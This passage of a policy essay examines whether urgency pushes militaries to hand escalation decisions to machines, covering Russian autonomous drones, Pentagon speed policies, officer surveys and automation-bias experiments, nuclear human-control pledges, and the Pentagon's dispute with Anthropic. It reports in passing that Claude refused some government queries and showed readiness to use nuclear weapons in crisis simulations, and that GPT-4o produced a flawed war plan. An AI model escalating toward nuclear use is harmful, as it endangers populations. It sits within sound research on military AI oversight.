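I think there is good evidence that Russia has sent drones that can choose their own aim point, and fairly good evidence that this was one of them. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, went further, saying that machines were making "decisions to strike". But according to the investigators, people had already decided to strike the petrol station.

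The software's choice of target may not have caused any deaths, either. According to Tom's Hardware, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. A developer could test for that fault at a range with a few walls. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing these drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. If so, the city's residents have been bearing the risks of the tests.

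Supporters of rapid fielding say that combat yields data that test ranges can't. The defenders of Zaporizhzhia have hung about 240 miles of netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. Russian engineers might never have thought to test against these defenses. But a drone without a radio can't send back what it saw, so using it in combat may teach the enemy more than it teaches the developer. Its makers have to learn the results some other way, perhaps from a second drone or from pictures online, while the Ukrainians have recovered several drones largely intact and read their code.

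### Replicator's missed target

Until recently the United States had fewer reasons to hurry, and its first big attempt shows that moving fast is hard even when speed is the goal. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months and offset China's advantage in numbers. When the two years ended, the press reported deliveries in the hundreds and blamed unreliable or expensive systems, slow production and software that did not coordinate drones from different companies well.

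The United States is still far behind Ukraine in acquiring small attack drones. According to NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте*, which cites Reuters, a Pentagon official expected Ukraine to build six to seven million of them in 2026, or about 500,000 a month. A $1.1 billion Pentagon programme was due to order just under 200,000 by February 2027, equal to about 12 days of Ukrainian production at that rate.

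Replicator is poor evidence that armed forces are cautious, because the Pentagon was trying to go faster and failed. If factories and software held it back, rather than doubts about autonomy, better factories and software will remove the obstacle. Congress has also been pushing for speed. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that lawmakers in both chambers worry that the Pentagon hasn't used the flexibility they have already given it.

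### "Imperfect alignment"

Pete Hegseth made speed a general rule in his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, telling the department to accept that the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means that a system pursues what its users intend. If Hegseth meant that, he was accepting that some military systems would sometimes do things their users did not intend.

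For a program that drafts supply forms, he is probably right. For the gun in the earlier example, he is right only if a fault would kill fewer than 320 people on average. The problem with the memo is that it covers both kinds of system and requires the same ranking of risks for every case, when the ranking should depend on the case.

Hegseth explained the policy a few days later at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez's official account of the speech, quotes him as promising "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". He then listed barriers to data sharing, authority to operate, "test and evaluation" and contracting, and said "we are blowing up these barriers." He probably saw testing itself as a barrier, since he listed it with authority to operate, a security approval that a system must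 get before it can run on a military network. He could also have meant that he would remove obstacles that slow testers down.

He had also set up a "barrier removal SWAT team" that could waive requirements not set by statute. The team can't waive the operational testing that the law requires of major programmes, but Military Times reported that rapid prototyping already falls outside the testing office's mandate. The senior review in Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not law, and Lopez doesn't say whether the team can waive it.

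The Pentagon's AI office was to define measures of "deployment velocity" within 30 days and report on them at least monthly. If a manager's superiors see a monthly figure for speed but none for errors found before deployment, the manager has a reason to stop looking for errors. Hegseth also said that AI must be "objectively truthful" and that the department must use it securely and lawfully, but it takes testing to show that a system meets those requirements.

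### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). Led by a four-star officer, the command would build autonomous and robotic systems and supply them to the rest of the armed forces. It would be the twelfth combatant command. The others include the regional headquarters that direct American forces in war (Peniston, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, 2026).

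The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the Pentagon doesn't expect to create it until about a year after the announcement. In the meantime, Project Agincourt will try out "warfighting acquisition", which brings operators together with entrepreneurs and moves decisions and money closer to frontline units. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that Hegseth said in mid-October that each service would also set up a component of the command. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will run the defence committees from January 2027, so Congress may have changed its priorities by the time the command is ready.

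Moving decisions toward the front has an advantage, because a sailor who finds that the gun misidentifies boats at sunset could tell the engineer the same day instead of waiting for a report to pass through five offices. But the unit that wants the weapon would also be judging it. Much will depend on whether a new command with "service-like authorities" has testers who don't answer to the people buying the drones, which Hegseth didn't specify in his announcement.

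### But these are tactical weapons

Skeptics of flash war can accept all of this and still argue that choosing an aim point is different from deciding to escalate. Software that aims a drone at a propane tank doesn't decide whether to attack a city, still less whether to use a nuclear weapon. Russia and Ukraine were at war for years before either let software choose an aim point, and their leaders still decide which regions and kinds of target to attack. The same governments can be reckless with cheap drones and still be careful with a missile force.

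This reply is right about most of the cases. Ukraine, for example, tested autonomous drones in Crimea on fuel stores and military equipment, which its forces had been attacking there for years with people at the controls. Some in the Ukrainian army also remain cautious. Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци*, which summarises a profile of Mykhailo Fedorov, reports that some commanders thought his plans for robotic war were detached from the reality of the trenches. Fedorov was defence minister at the time and has since lost his post.

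However, the line between tactical and strategic is less clear than the reply assumes. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled attack drones into Russia in trucks and used them against aircraft at several bases, claiming to have hit 41. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that when some of the drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads armed automatically when they detected a target. The drones were small and cheap, but the aircraft included long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russian doctrine lists attacks that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response among the possible grounds for nuclear use.

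In that case, people decided to escalate. By Zelensky's account the preparations took more than a year and a half, so they had time to think. Jamming affected only how the drones completed the attack. But if a small software fault had made a drone that lost its link lock on to a warning radar instead of a bomber, Russia might have taken it for the start of a nuclear attack, even though procurement officers would class the drone as a tactical weapon.

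Fedorov said autonomous weapons "are the new nuclear weapons" because countries that have them will be protected. He was talking about deterring an invasion, and he didn't propose letting a machine decide when to widen a war. But a minister who thinks his country's survival depends on such weapons has the same motive to rush that Horowitz expects of a state that fears losing its nuclear forces.

The push for speed also includes software that isn't a weapon. Agent Network, one of the projects Hegseth ordered in the January memo, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The regional commander's staff would use that kind of tool to forecast a salvo and rank a strike on the coastal base. If the Pentagon fields it on the same terms as a cheap drone and tests it afterward, urgency will affect a decision to escalate even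 though the same people still have the authority to make it.

### What would count as evidence

A few kinds of record would show urgency moving the authority itself, or leaving it in human hands only on paper:

- an order that lets an autonomous weapon attack a kind of target, or enter a territory, that no commander has yet approved
- an urgent waiver for a weapon whose targets include an opponent's warning radars or nuclear forces
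- a regional headquarters that used planning software before operational testing and approved its proposed strikes faster than staff could check them
- a rule that lets a system carry out the next step of a plan if it loses contact with the commander

No public record appears to show any of these. The clearest case of urgency shifting authority over escalation is still Eisenhower's predelegation, which gave that authority to generals rather than machines.

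The missing records support the skeptics only modestly, because governments would classify all four kinds of evidence. Congress should at least hear of a waiver, but nobody would learn the approval time at a regional headquarters unless someone there had decided to record it. The third kind is therefore the most likely to exist without outsiders knowing, and the January policy also makes it the most likely of the four to exist at all.

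## What officers and players choose when they are tested

Outsiders can't see how quickly a regional headquarters approves a machine's proposals in a real crisis, so researchers have studied invented crises. Some asked officers which machines they trust. Others gave people bad advice, or put them in charge of a fictional nuclear-armed country, and recorded what they did. The skeptics' account fits the officers' stated views fairly well, but it fits less well with how people acted when they had a problem to solve.

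### Officers who support what they distrust

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where many future generals and admirals study. Each officer read about a military technology that used AI. Four groups read versions that specified the type of decision (tactical or strategic) and the type of oversight (human or machine), and a baseline group read a version that specified neither. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five.

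The officers trusted AI least when it made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Trust in that version was 18.8% below the baseline, and support was 18.3% below. When humans oversaw strategic AI, trust was 10.5% below. Skeptics would expect officers to be most wary of the version that came closest to running a war.

The officers' views on tactical AI under machine oversight are less reassuring. They supported it more than any of the other three versions, and significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that officers expect such systems to find and strike targets faster than an enemy can, and may feel obliged to accept them. The destroyer's automatic guns are a system of this kind. If the captain's superiors think like these officers, they may send the guns to the strait despite doubting them.

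The officers were a convenience sample, so they do not represent the American armed forces as a whole. They also rated only a description, and nobody asked them to approve a purchase or turn anything on.

A second survey at the same colleges, also in October 2023, tested which features of a technology affect officers' trust in it. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) had each officer rate nine imaginary technologies for use in a large war against a peer adversary. He randomly varied nine features of the technologies, including precision, autonomy, civilian deaths and regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a human. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that AI was a big part of the future.

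Even full autonomy scored above the midpoint of the scale, so these officers were less hostile to it than some of their comments suggest. Civilian deaths mattered much more to them than autonomy did. Trust fell to 0.47 when the technology killed the most civilians, regardless of how it performed otherwise. A real commander would not know the number of civilian deaths when deciding whether to use the system.

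Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, and argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war. But the scenario described a technology the Army was using in an ongoing war. The survey did not cover whether a machine should advise a president to start or widen one. Lushenko also acknowledges that the survey could not reproduce the anxiety and sleep loss of a crisis.

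Lushenko cites a 2019 study by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, which found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. This is only indirect evidence about autonomy, because humans also choose the targets for drones like the American Reaper. A soldier who asks for a crewed jet may simply want the pilot closer to the fight.

### Cadets and bad advice

Attitudes don't show whether an officer would notice that a machine was wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested this in May 2025 by giving some false recommendations to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

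The participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. In each of ten rounds they had seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

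The main comparison used the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. This is some of the best evidence for the skeptics, because the cadets usually kept to what they had seen even though they had little time.

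The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds. The public identified 52%, about what guessing would produce with two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this problem, but the comparison would be more convincing if both groups had known the task equally well.

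Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of these trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that people were more likely to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice. That probably overstates how stubborn the cadets were. Their figure covers 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if the researchers had counted every easy round with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Because the researchers defined following advice as switching to it, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept his answer would count as rejecting its advice.

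The advice should have been correct in about 258 of the 516 trials, and the cadets kept their first answers in 229 of those. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, the AI's advice matched them in about 199 trials. By this rough calculation, the cadets rejected good advice in only about 30 of the 59 trials where it would have corrected them. They might still have refused help half the time when they needed it, but the published percentage can't establish that.

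They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference. An armed force would want officers to respond to test records this way if the records are accurate, but a good record from a weak test would make them trust the machine too much.

The destroyer's captain also has a harder job than the cadets did, because they could look at the aircraft and he may see only a symbol that the software has already labelled. The experiment therefore shows how well people resist automation bias when they have independent evidence, but it reveals little about what they do without it.

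Commanders can also decide how much checking is done. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve each target from Lavender were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If commanders set that level too low, better training for operators would not correct it.

### A little knowledge

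The public sample came from an earlier, larger experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. They wanted to know whether people who knew more about AI relied on it more sensibly.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

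If officers follow the same pattern, a one-day course on AI could make them worse at supervising it by replacing a beginner's suspicion with unjustified confidence. They might need a longer course to learn where the system fails. Lushenko's 2023 survey offers some support for this, since officers with more education trusted military AI less.

The evidence is weakest for people who know a lot about AI, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. Horowitz and Kahn also assumed that members of the public would do the task much as military personnel would. The cadets' results cast doubt on this, so the curve may look different for trained officers.

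### Teams that feared losing their weapons

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a wargame to study how people decide to control a nuclear arsenal. The 580 players, divided into 115 teams, included naval officers, nuclear specialists, diplomats and students. About 71% were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience.

Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first crisis, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the region as its own. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. The organisers told some teams that they had a cyber weapon that would probably prevent the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. They told others that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. They told the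 remaining teams both of these things, or neither.

| What the team believed | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Each side could cut off the other | 38% | 11% |
| Only it could cut off the neighbour | 41% | 21% |
| Only the neighbour could cut it off | 28% | 0% |
| Neither could cut off the other | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and only 9% of teams did in the second, although 81% put their forces on alert. Every team that used nuclear weapons also had a cyber weapon, so vulnerability alone did not lead any team to use them. Among players whose country was vulnerable and had no cyber weapon, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

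But fear affected how players controlled the weapons. Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" responded to the vulnerability by giving launch authority to lower commanders or automating it. Their discussion includes no percentage for either choice, so the game is better evidence that ordinary players will consider these measures than of how often governments would adopt them.

The plans are alarming. One team wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another planned to let lower commanders launch in response to a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and to tell the neighbour so. Under that plan, a commander who lost contact would have to work out whether an enemy or a broken cable was responsible. A third planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own authority if the country suffered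 a nuclear attack or lost the war.

These players apparently saw no conflict between avoiding nuclear war and loosening control over nuclear weapons. They wanted to be sure they could retaliate and to discourage the neighbour from attacking the network. In the game, these goals, which form the "always" half of the always/never dilemma, outweighed the distrust of machines that skeptics rely on.

The game made automation look more attractive than it might be in practice, though. Schneider and colleagues deliberately gave the players an extreme threat, which they say would be unlikely unless a country had a highly centralised command network with very few backups. They also told vulnerable teams it was unclear how to fix the weakness, whereas a real government could add independent communications links before a crisis. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command nodes can create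 incentives to escalate deliberately, which is another reason to spread the network out.

The teams also did not have to face the consequences of their plans. Each crisis lasted one move and had no live opponent, so no team saw its automatic system misread a signal and launch. A team could create a dead hand by writing a sentence, while a real government would need years to build and test one. Predelegation would be much easier for a real government to adopt, because a president can do it with a written order, as Eisenhower did.

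### "The machine said it was okay"

The Army War College has since tried giving players an AI adviser. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game on 18 July 2025 for officers taking a course for theatre army staffs, which plan operations across a whole region. One team used Donovan, Scale AI's planning tool, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

The team asked the model for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan looked reasonable but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this half an hour later, yet one of them still defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team had settled on the first answer, which delayed the changes it needed to make. The team nearly lost the game because of this mistake.

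On 1 July, in another exercise at the college, students training as Army strategists prepared a response to a Chinese cyber attack. Unlike the people in the other exercise, who deferred to the machine after they had found its mistake, these students rejected the model's advice on escalation. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than its first recommendation.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they don't report a comparison with teams that had no model. A human planner could also have forgotten the resource limits, and the students might have softened a first draft written by a person too. It is therefore unclear how much the model changed the result in either case.

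GPT-4o is also much less capable than the models available in late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But better advice can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The team in July caught the error within half an hour, but it might not have looked for one after a year of good plans.

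### What people do when nobody can die

The war college officers distrusted machines that made strategic decisions, while some players in the nuclear game wanted to automate a launch. The two groups were mostly different people, so the results don't prove that officers abandon their principles under pressure. The officers were also giving their opinions of machines in a survey, whereas the players faced a frightening problem that automation seemed to solve. An officer could sincerely distrust strategic AI and still choose a dead hand if he thought he was about to lose his missiles.

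Researchers could test whether officers' survey answers predict their choices in a crisis by surveying them and then having the same people play the game. They could tell half the teams that their network was vulnerable, offer backup communications instead of automation, and send occasional false alarms to any automated system. If officers who had said they distrusted automation chose it anyway, their survey answers would be a poor guide to what they would do in a crisis. If most of them chose the backup links, the skeptics would have much better evidence than they have now.

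Games have advantages over surveys. In one comparison by Schneider and colleagues, 97.5% of people who played an online version of their game answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73% of people who read the same scenario in a survey. Players also argue with one another. In one game, the player acting as head of state wanted to use nuclear weapons, and the rest of the cabinet overruled and impeached him.

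The lack of real deaths could bias the results either way. Players might take more risks because nobody will suffer, which would make their reluctance to use nuclear weapons stronger evidence about real leaders than their plans for automation. But players also don't fear losing a city or an arsenal, and that fear might push a real leader further toward automation. *Evidence of the unthinkable*, a paper on experimental wargames, opens with the British nuclear strategist Michael Quinlan's observation that there has been no evidence since 1945 of how events might unfold after nuclear use. Researchers therefore can't check their games against a recent nuclear war.

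Future experiments could at least test more kinds of people. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments and other funders to support many more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear decisions. Most of the military evidence so far is American. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* calls studies of Australian and Korean soldiers more descriptive than experimental. Horowitz and Kahn included city residents in Russia and China, but not military officers from either country. None of these experiments tested the people who would make the choice in the states that Horowitz expects to be most tempted to automate.

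## Do political leaders restrain the armed forces or push them?

In a democracy, elected leaders and the officials they appoint make the final decision on whether their country uses a machine, even if officers distrust it. This is called civilian control of the military. Skeptics of flash war count on it to ensure that humans decide whether to escalate.

A general has to win the battle, while a president also has to consider whether it is worth fighting. In the strait, the president may know of secret talks with the coastal state unknown to anyone on the destroyer, and he has to face voters and allies. One might therefore expect civilians to be more cautious than their officers, and sometimes they have been. Kennedy ordered locks on nuclear weapons in Europe despite the Joint Chiefs' objections, and Eisenhower was less ready to strike first than LeMay was.

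But civilian control only determines whose wishes prevail. Officers who would obey an order to keep a person in the loop would probably also obey an order to remove that person. Suppose a president would want to automate some dangerous task in 30% of crises, and his generals, independently, would also want to in 30%. If either side could block the change, it would happen in 9% of crises. If the generals obey the president, it would happen in 30%, the same as if they decided alone. So civilian control reduces the risk only when the leader is more cautious than the generals.

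Officers can still warn, delay and ask for more tests. They may also refuse an unlawful order, but an order to connect planning software to a missile battery isn't obviously unlawful. A defense secretary can also rewrite Directive 3000.09 on his own authority. Civilians aren't always more cautious than officers. President Bush put missile defense into service before engineers had finished testing it, and in 1968 the Joint Chiefs supported making nuclear retaliation less automatic.

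### What the nuclear pledges cover

Political leaders' clearest promises are about nuclear weapons. To compare these promises, suppose a satellite detects a launch. Software combines the satellite's signal with radar data and reports an attack, and another program ranks the president's options. The president chooses one, and crews carry out the order.

In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". That covers a president's choice, but it may not cover the software that warns of an attack. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. Their promise covers warnings and advice as well as the launch.

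Congress chose a third wording in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This protects the last step, so software could report the attack and rank the options without breaching the policy, provided that people carried out the order. The wording would be satisfied even if a crew member turned a key in response to a false alarm.

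The table lists the positions that the Arms Control Association had collected by July 2026. The last column is an interpretation of the governments' wording that they have not stated explicitly.

| State | Position | Does it cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (May 2026) | Yes |
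| Britain | Keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times (2022), plus the joint promise with the United States and France | Yes, through the joint promise |
| France | The joint promise of 2022, which it cited again in 2026 | Yes |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024); humans take "ultimate responsibility" and relevant weapons stay under human control (2025) | Unclear |
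| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role", with strict oversight by the top leadership (2026) | Unclear |
| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" remain under human control (February 2026) | Unclear |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons; endorsed a 2024 summit document with the "informing and executing" wording | Yes, through the summit document |

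Even the American wording has changed slightly. The 2022 version covered "all actions" critical to informing the president, which seems to require a person at every important step. The 2026 commitment is to a human in the loop "in all cases", which one person somewhere in the process might satisfy. The drafters may not have intended any difference, but an official who wanted to automate a step could cite the new wording.

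The military already uses AI in the "informing" part. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March that AI had become "integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". An officer who reads the AI's output and passes it on counts as a human in the loop, but whether he could spot an error depends on what other information he has, which none of the pledges addresses.

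The states have not agreed on definitions and cannot verify one another's promises. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. A report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), found that states had yet to define which actions must remain under human oversight. It also found no clear official position from Israel or North Korea.

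Verification would be difficult even if governments wanted it. Satellites that count missile silos can't show which program ranks the president's options, and engineers could change the program after inspectors left. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, proposes keeping AI warning systems physically disconnected from launch systems, which inspectors could at least check. But a disconnected system could still determine the president's decision if an officer read out its output and the president believed it.

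The United States tried to spread the pledge by including a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons in a 2023 declaration on military AI, but dropped the sentence while seeking other countries' support. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons feared that the sentence might make a human decision to use them look legitimate. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a nonbinding resolution urging nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which AI in their command systems would never start a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself.

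A law would be harder for a president to discard than a pledge. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished in June 2026, would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". That would write the weak claim, that no state will formally delegate the decision, into American law. The draft omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so the committee was restraining the armed forces on nuclear launch while pushing them to use AI more widely elsewhere.

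### An older law on rising missiles

In the late 1980s, Congress had already required an "affirmative human decision" for strategic defences that would fire on ballistic missiles while they were still rising. This rule came up earlier in connection with the Patriot, but its wording would not directly cover that system, which shoots at missiles on their way down.

A rising rocket may be carrying a satellite or taking part in a test, and shooting it down over the country that launched it could start a war. The word "affirmative" means that someone must approve the shot. Having a sailor who could stop the automatic gun, as on the destroyer, would not be enough.

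The approval could still be hurried. Suppose the rocket's engines burn for four minutes, the sensors need one minute to identify it and the interceptor needs two and a half to reach it. The officer would then have 30 seconds to decide. Pressing a key would satisfy the law, even if he had no time to check whether anyone had announced a satellite launch.

Bode and Watts treated the requirement as current law in 2021, but Congress often revises its rules on missile defence, so it may no longer apply in late 2026. If it does, it requires human approval for a type of missile defence that the United States has never fielded. Other rules govern the main decision to launch nuclear weapons.

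### Trump's order to move faster

Outside nuclear command, American political leaders have recently put more effort into speed. President Trump's order of 5 June 2026 on military and intelligence AI replaced a memorandum that Biden issued in 2024. It also called for the overdue update of Directive 3000.09. In the text, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for depending too heavily on single suppliers, and argues that America's competitors are deploying their own systems with little regard for human oversight.

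Trump told agencies to make the most advanced commercial AI models broadly available "without delay" and gave the agencies 120 days to speed up purchasing. He also told them to develop standard testing methods and plan a test range for AI. He left commanders responsible for how they use AI. The public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but the administration had repeated the nuclear pledge a month earlier, so the omission is weak evidence that it wanted to abandon the pledge.

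Specialists disagree about the order. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it a decisive shift from prioritizing caution to prioritizing speed. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz sees more continuity than change, because both presidents held people accountable for what AI does. He adds that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks on their own power, and many in Congress doubt that this White House does.

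These readings can both be true, because a president can keep the same people responsible while giving them less time to examine what they are responsible for. The order would leave the regional commander's authority intact, and his staff would probably get the planning software sooner. Whether they also got good test results would depend on the testers.

The order adds one new kind of control by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, although they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

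There is a good reason for the ban on a supplier's "off switch". A captain would not want the company that wrote his defence software to turn it off during a missile attack, whether because it objected politically or because it had been hacked. But a supplier might also be the first to discover a dangerous fault. Su and colleagues note that major technology companies promised in 2024 to build something like a kill switch for models whose risks became intolerable. Under Trump's order, a company could warn the government about such a fault, but officials would decide whether to switch the system off.

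### The dispute with Anthropic

Most people took that part of the order as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes".

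Anthropic and the Pentagon were far apart on weapons because American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit than the government had set for itself. If the right officials approved the hunting drone described earlier, it would be lawful, and the Pentagon could have used Claude in it.

The two 2026 studies of language models in nuclear crises support some limit of this kind. Claude was much readier to use nuclear weapons in one study than in the other, so a tester could not be sure how it would behave in a real crisis. Neither study tested a drone, though. A government could also accept the technical point and still object to a company's veto, because voters can remove a president who uses weapons recklessly but not a supplier's executives.

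Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the Pentagon's stated fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. In court, the government cited an agency where Claude had refused queries from researchers and a possible operation that Anthropic had said would breach its terms. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, barring its products from Pentagon contracts.

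Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under one law. The judge called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation.

The law in the California case defines the risk as what an "adversary" might do to a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court in Washington found that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. The majority also thought Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, whereas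 the California judge thought he was punishing the company for speaking out. The dissenting judge in Washington would have required malicious intent under the second law too.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 18 November the administration urged the court to decline, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing because it had overturned pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. The court had not decided by late November, and the exclusion from Pentagon contracts remained in force under the second law.

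The dispute complicates the skeptics' argument that armed forces will reject unreliable machines that might do something unexpected. The Pentagon objected partly because the machine might refuse to do something, which it treated as a reliability problem. A model that obeys every order would solve that problem but remove a possible check, just as replacing an officer who might hesitate to turn a launch key with a computer that always turns it would. Refusal by software is a poor safeguard, since the model may refuse a good order for a bad reason. Still, "reliable" can describe a machine that is more likely to act when ordered, as well as one that is less likely to act by mistake.

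In this case, political leaders asked for fewer limits while a private company tried to keep one, though nobody proposed letting Claude choose when to widen a war. The company's refusal may not slow the military much. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks.

### Rulers who distrust their officers

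An authoritarian ruler can ignore most of the courts, voters and contractors that complicate an American president's plans. Singer expects such a ruler to keep control himself, but Horowitz expects machines that never disobey to tempt him. Who is right depends on what the machine is supposed to do.

A machine that only relays a ruler's orders can make them more likely to be carried out without taking any of his authority. Suppose an order has to pass through three officers, each of whom would refuse a valid order 5% of the time. The order would fail 14% of the time. If the ruler replaced two of the officers with machines that each fail 1% of the time, it would fail 7% of the time.

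He has also lost two chances to catch a mistake. If his order rests on a false alarm and each officer has an independent 20% chance of stopping it, three officers would stop it 49% of the time, and one officer only 20%. A ruler worried about a coup may give more weight to disloyalty than to false alarms, because disloyal officers threaten him every day and a false alarm may never come.

If a ruler fears that a first strike will kill him, somebody or something else must be able to order retaliation. Eisenhower dealt with that danger by authorising generals in advance. An autocrat may think a general with authority to launch is more dangerous than the enemy, which makes automatic retaliation more attractive. That would give a machine real authority, though only after the ruler's death.

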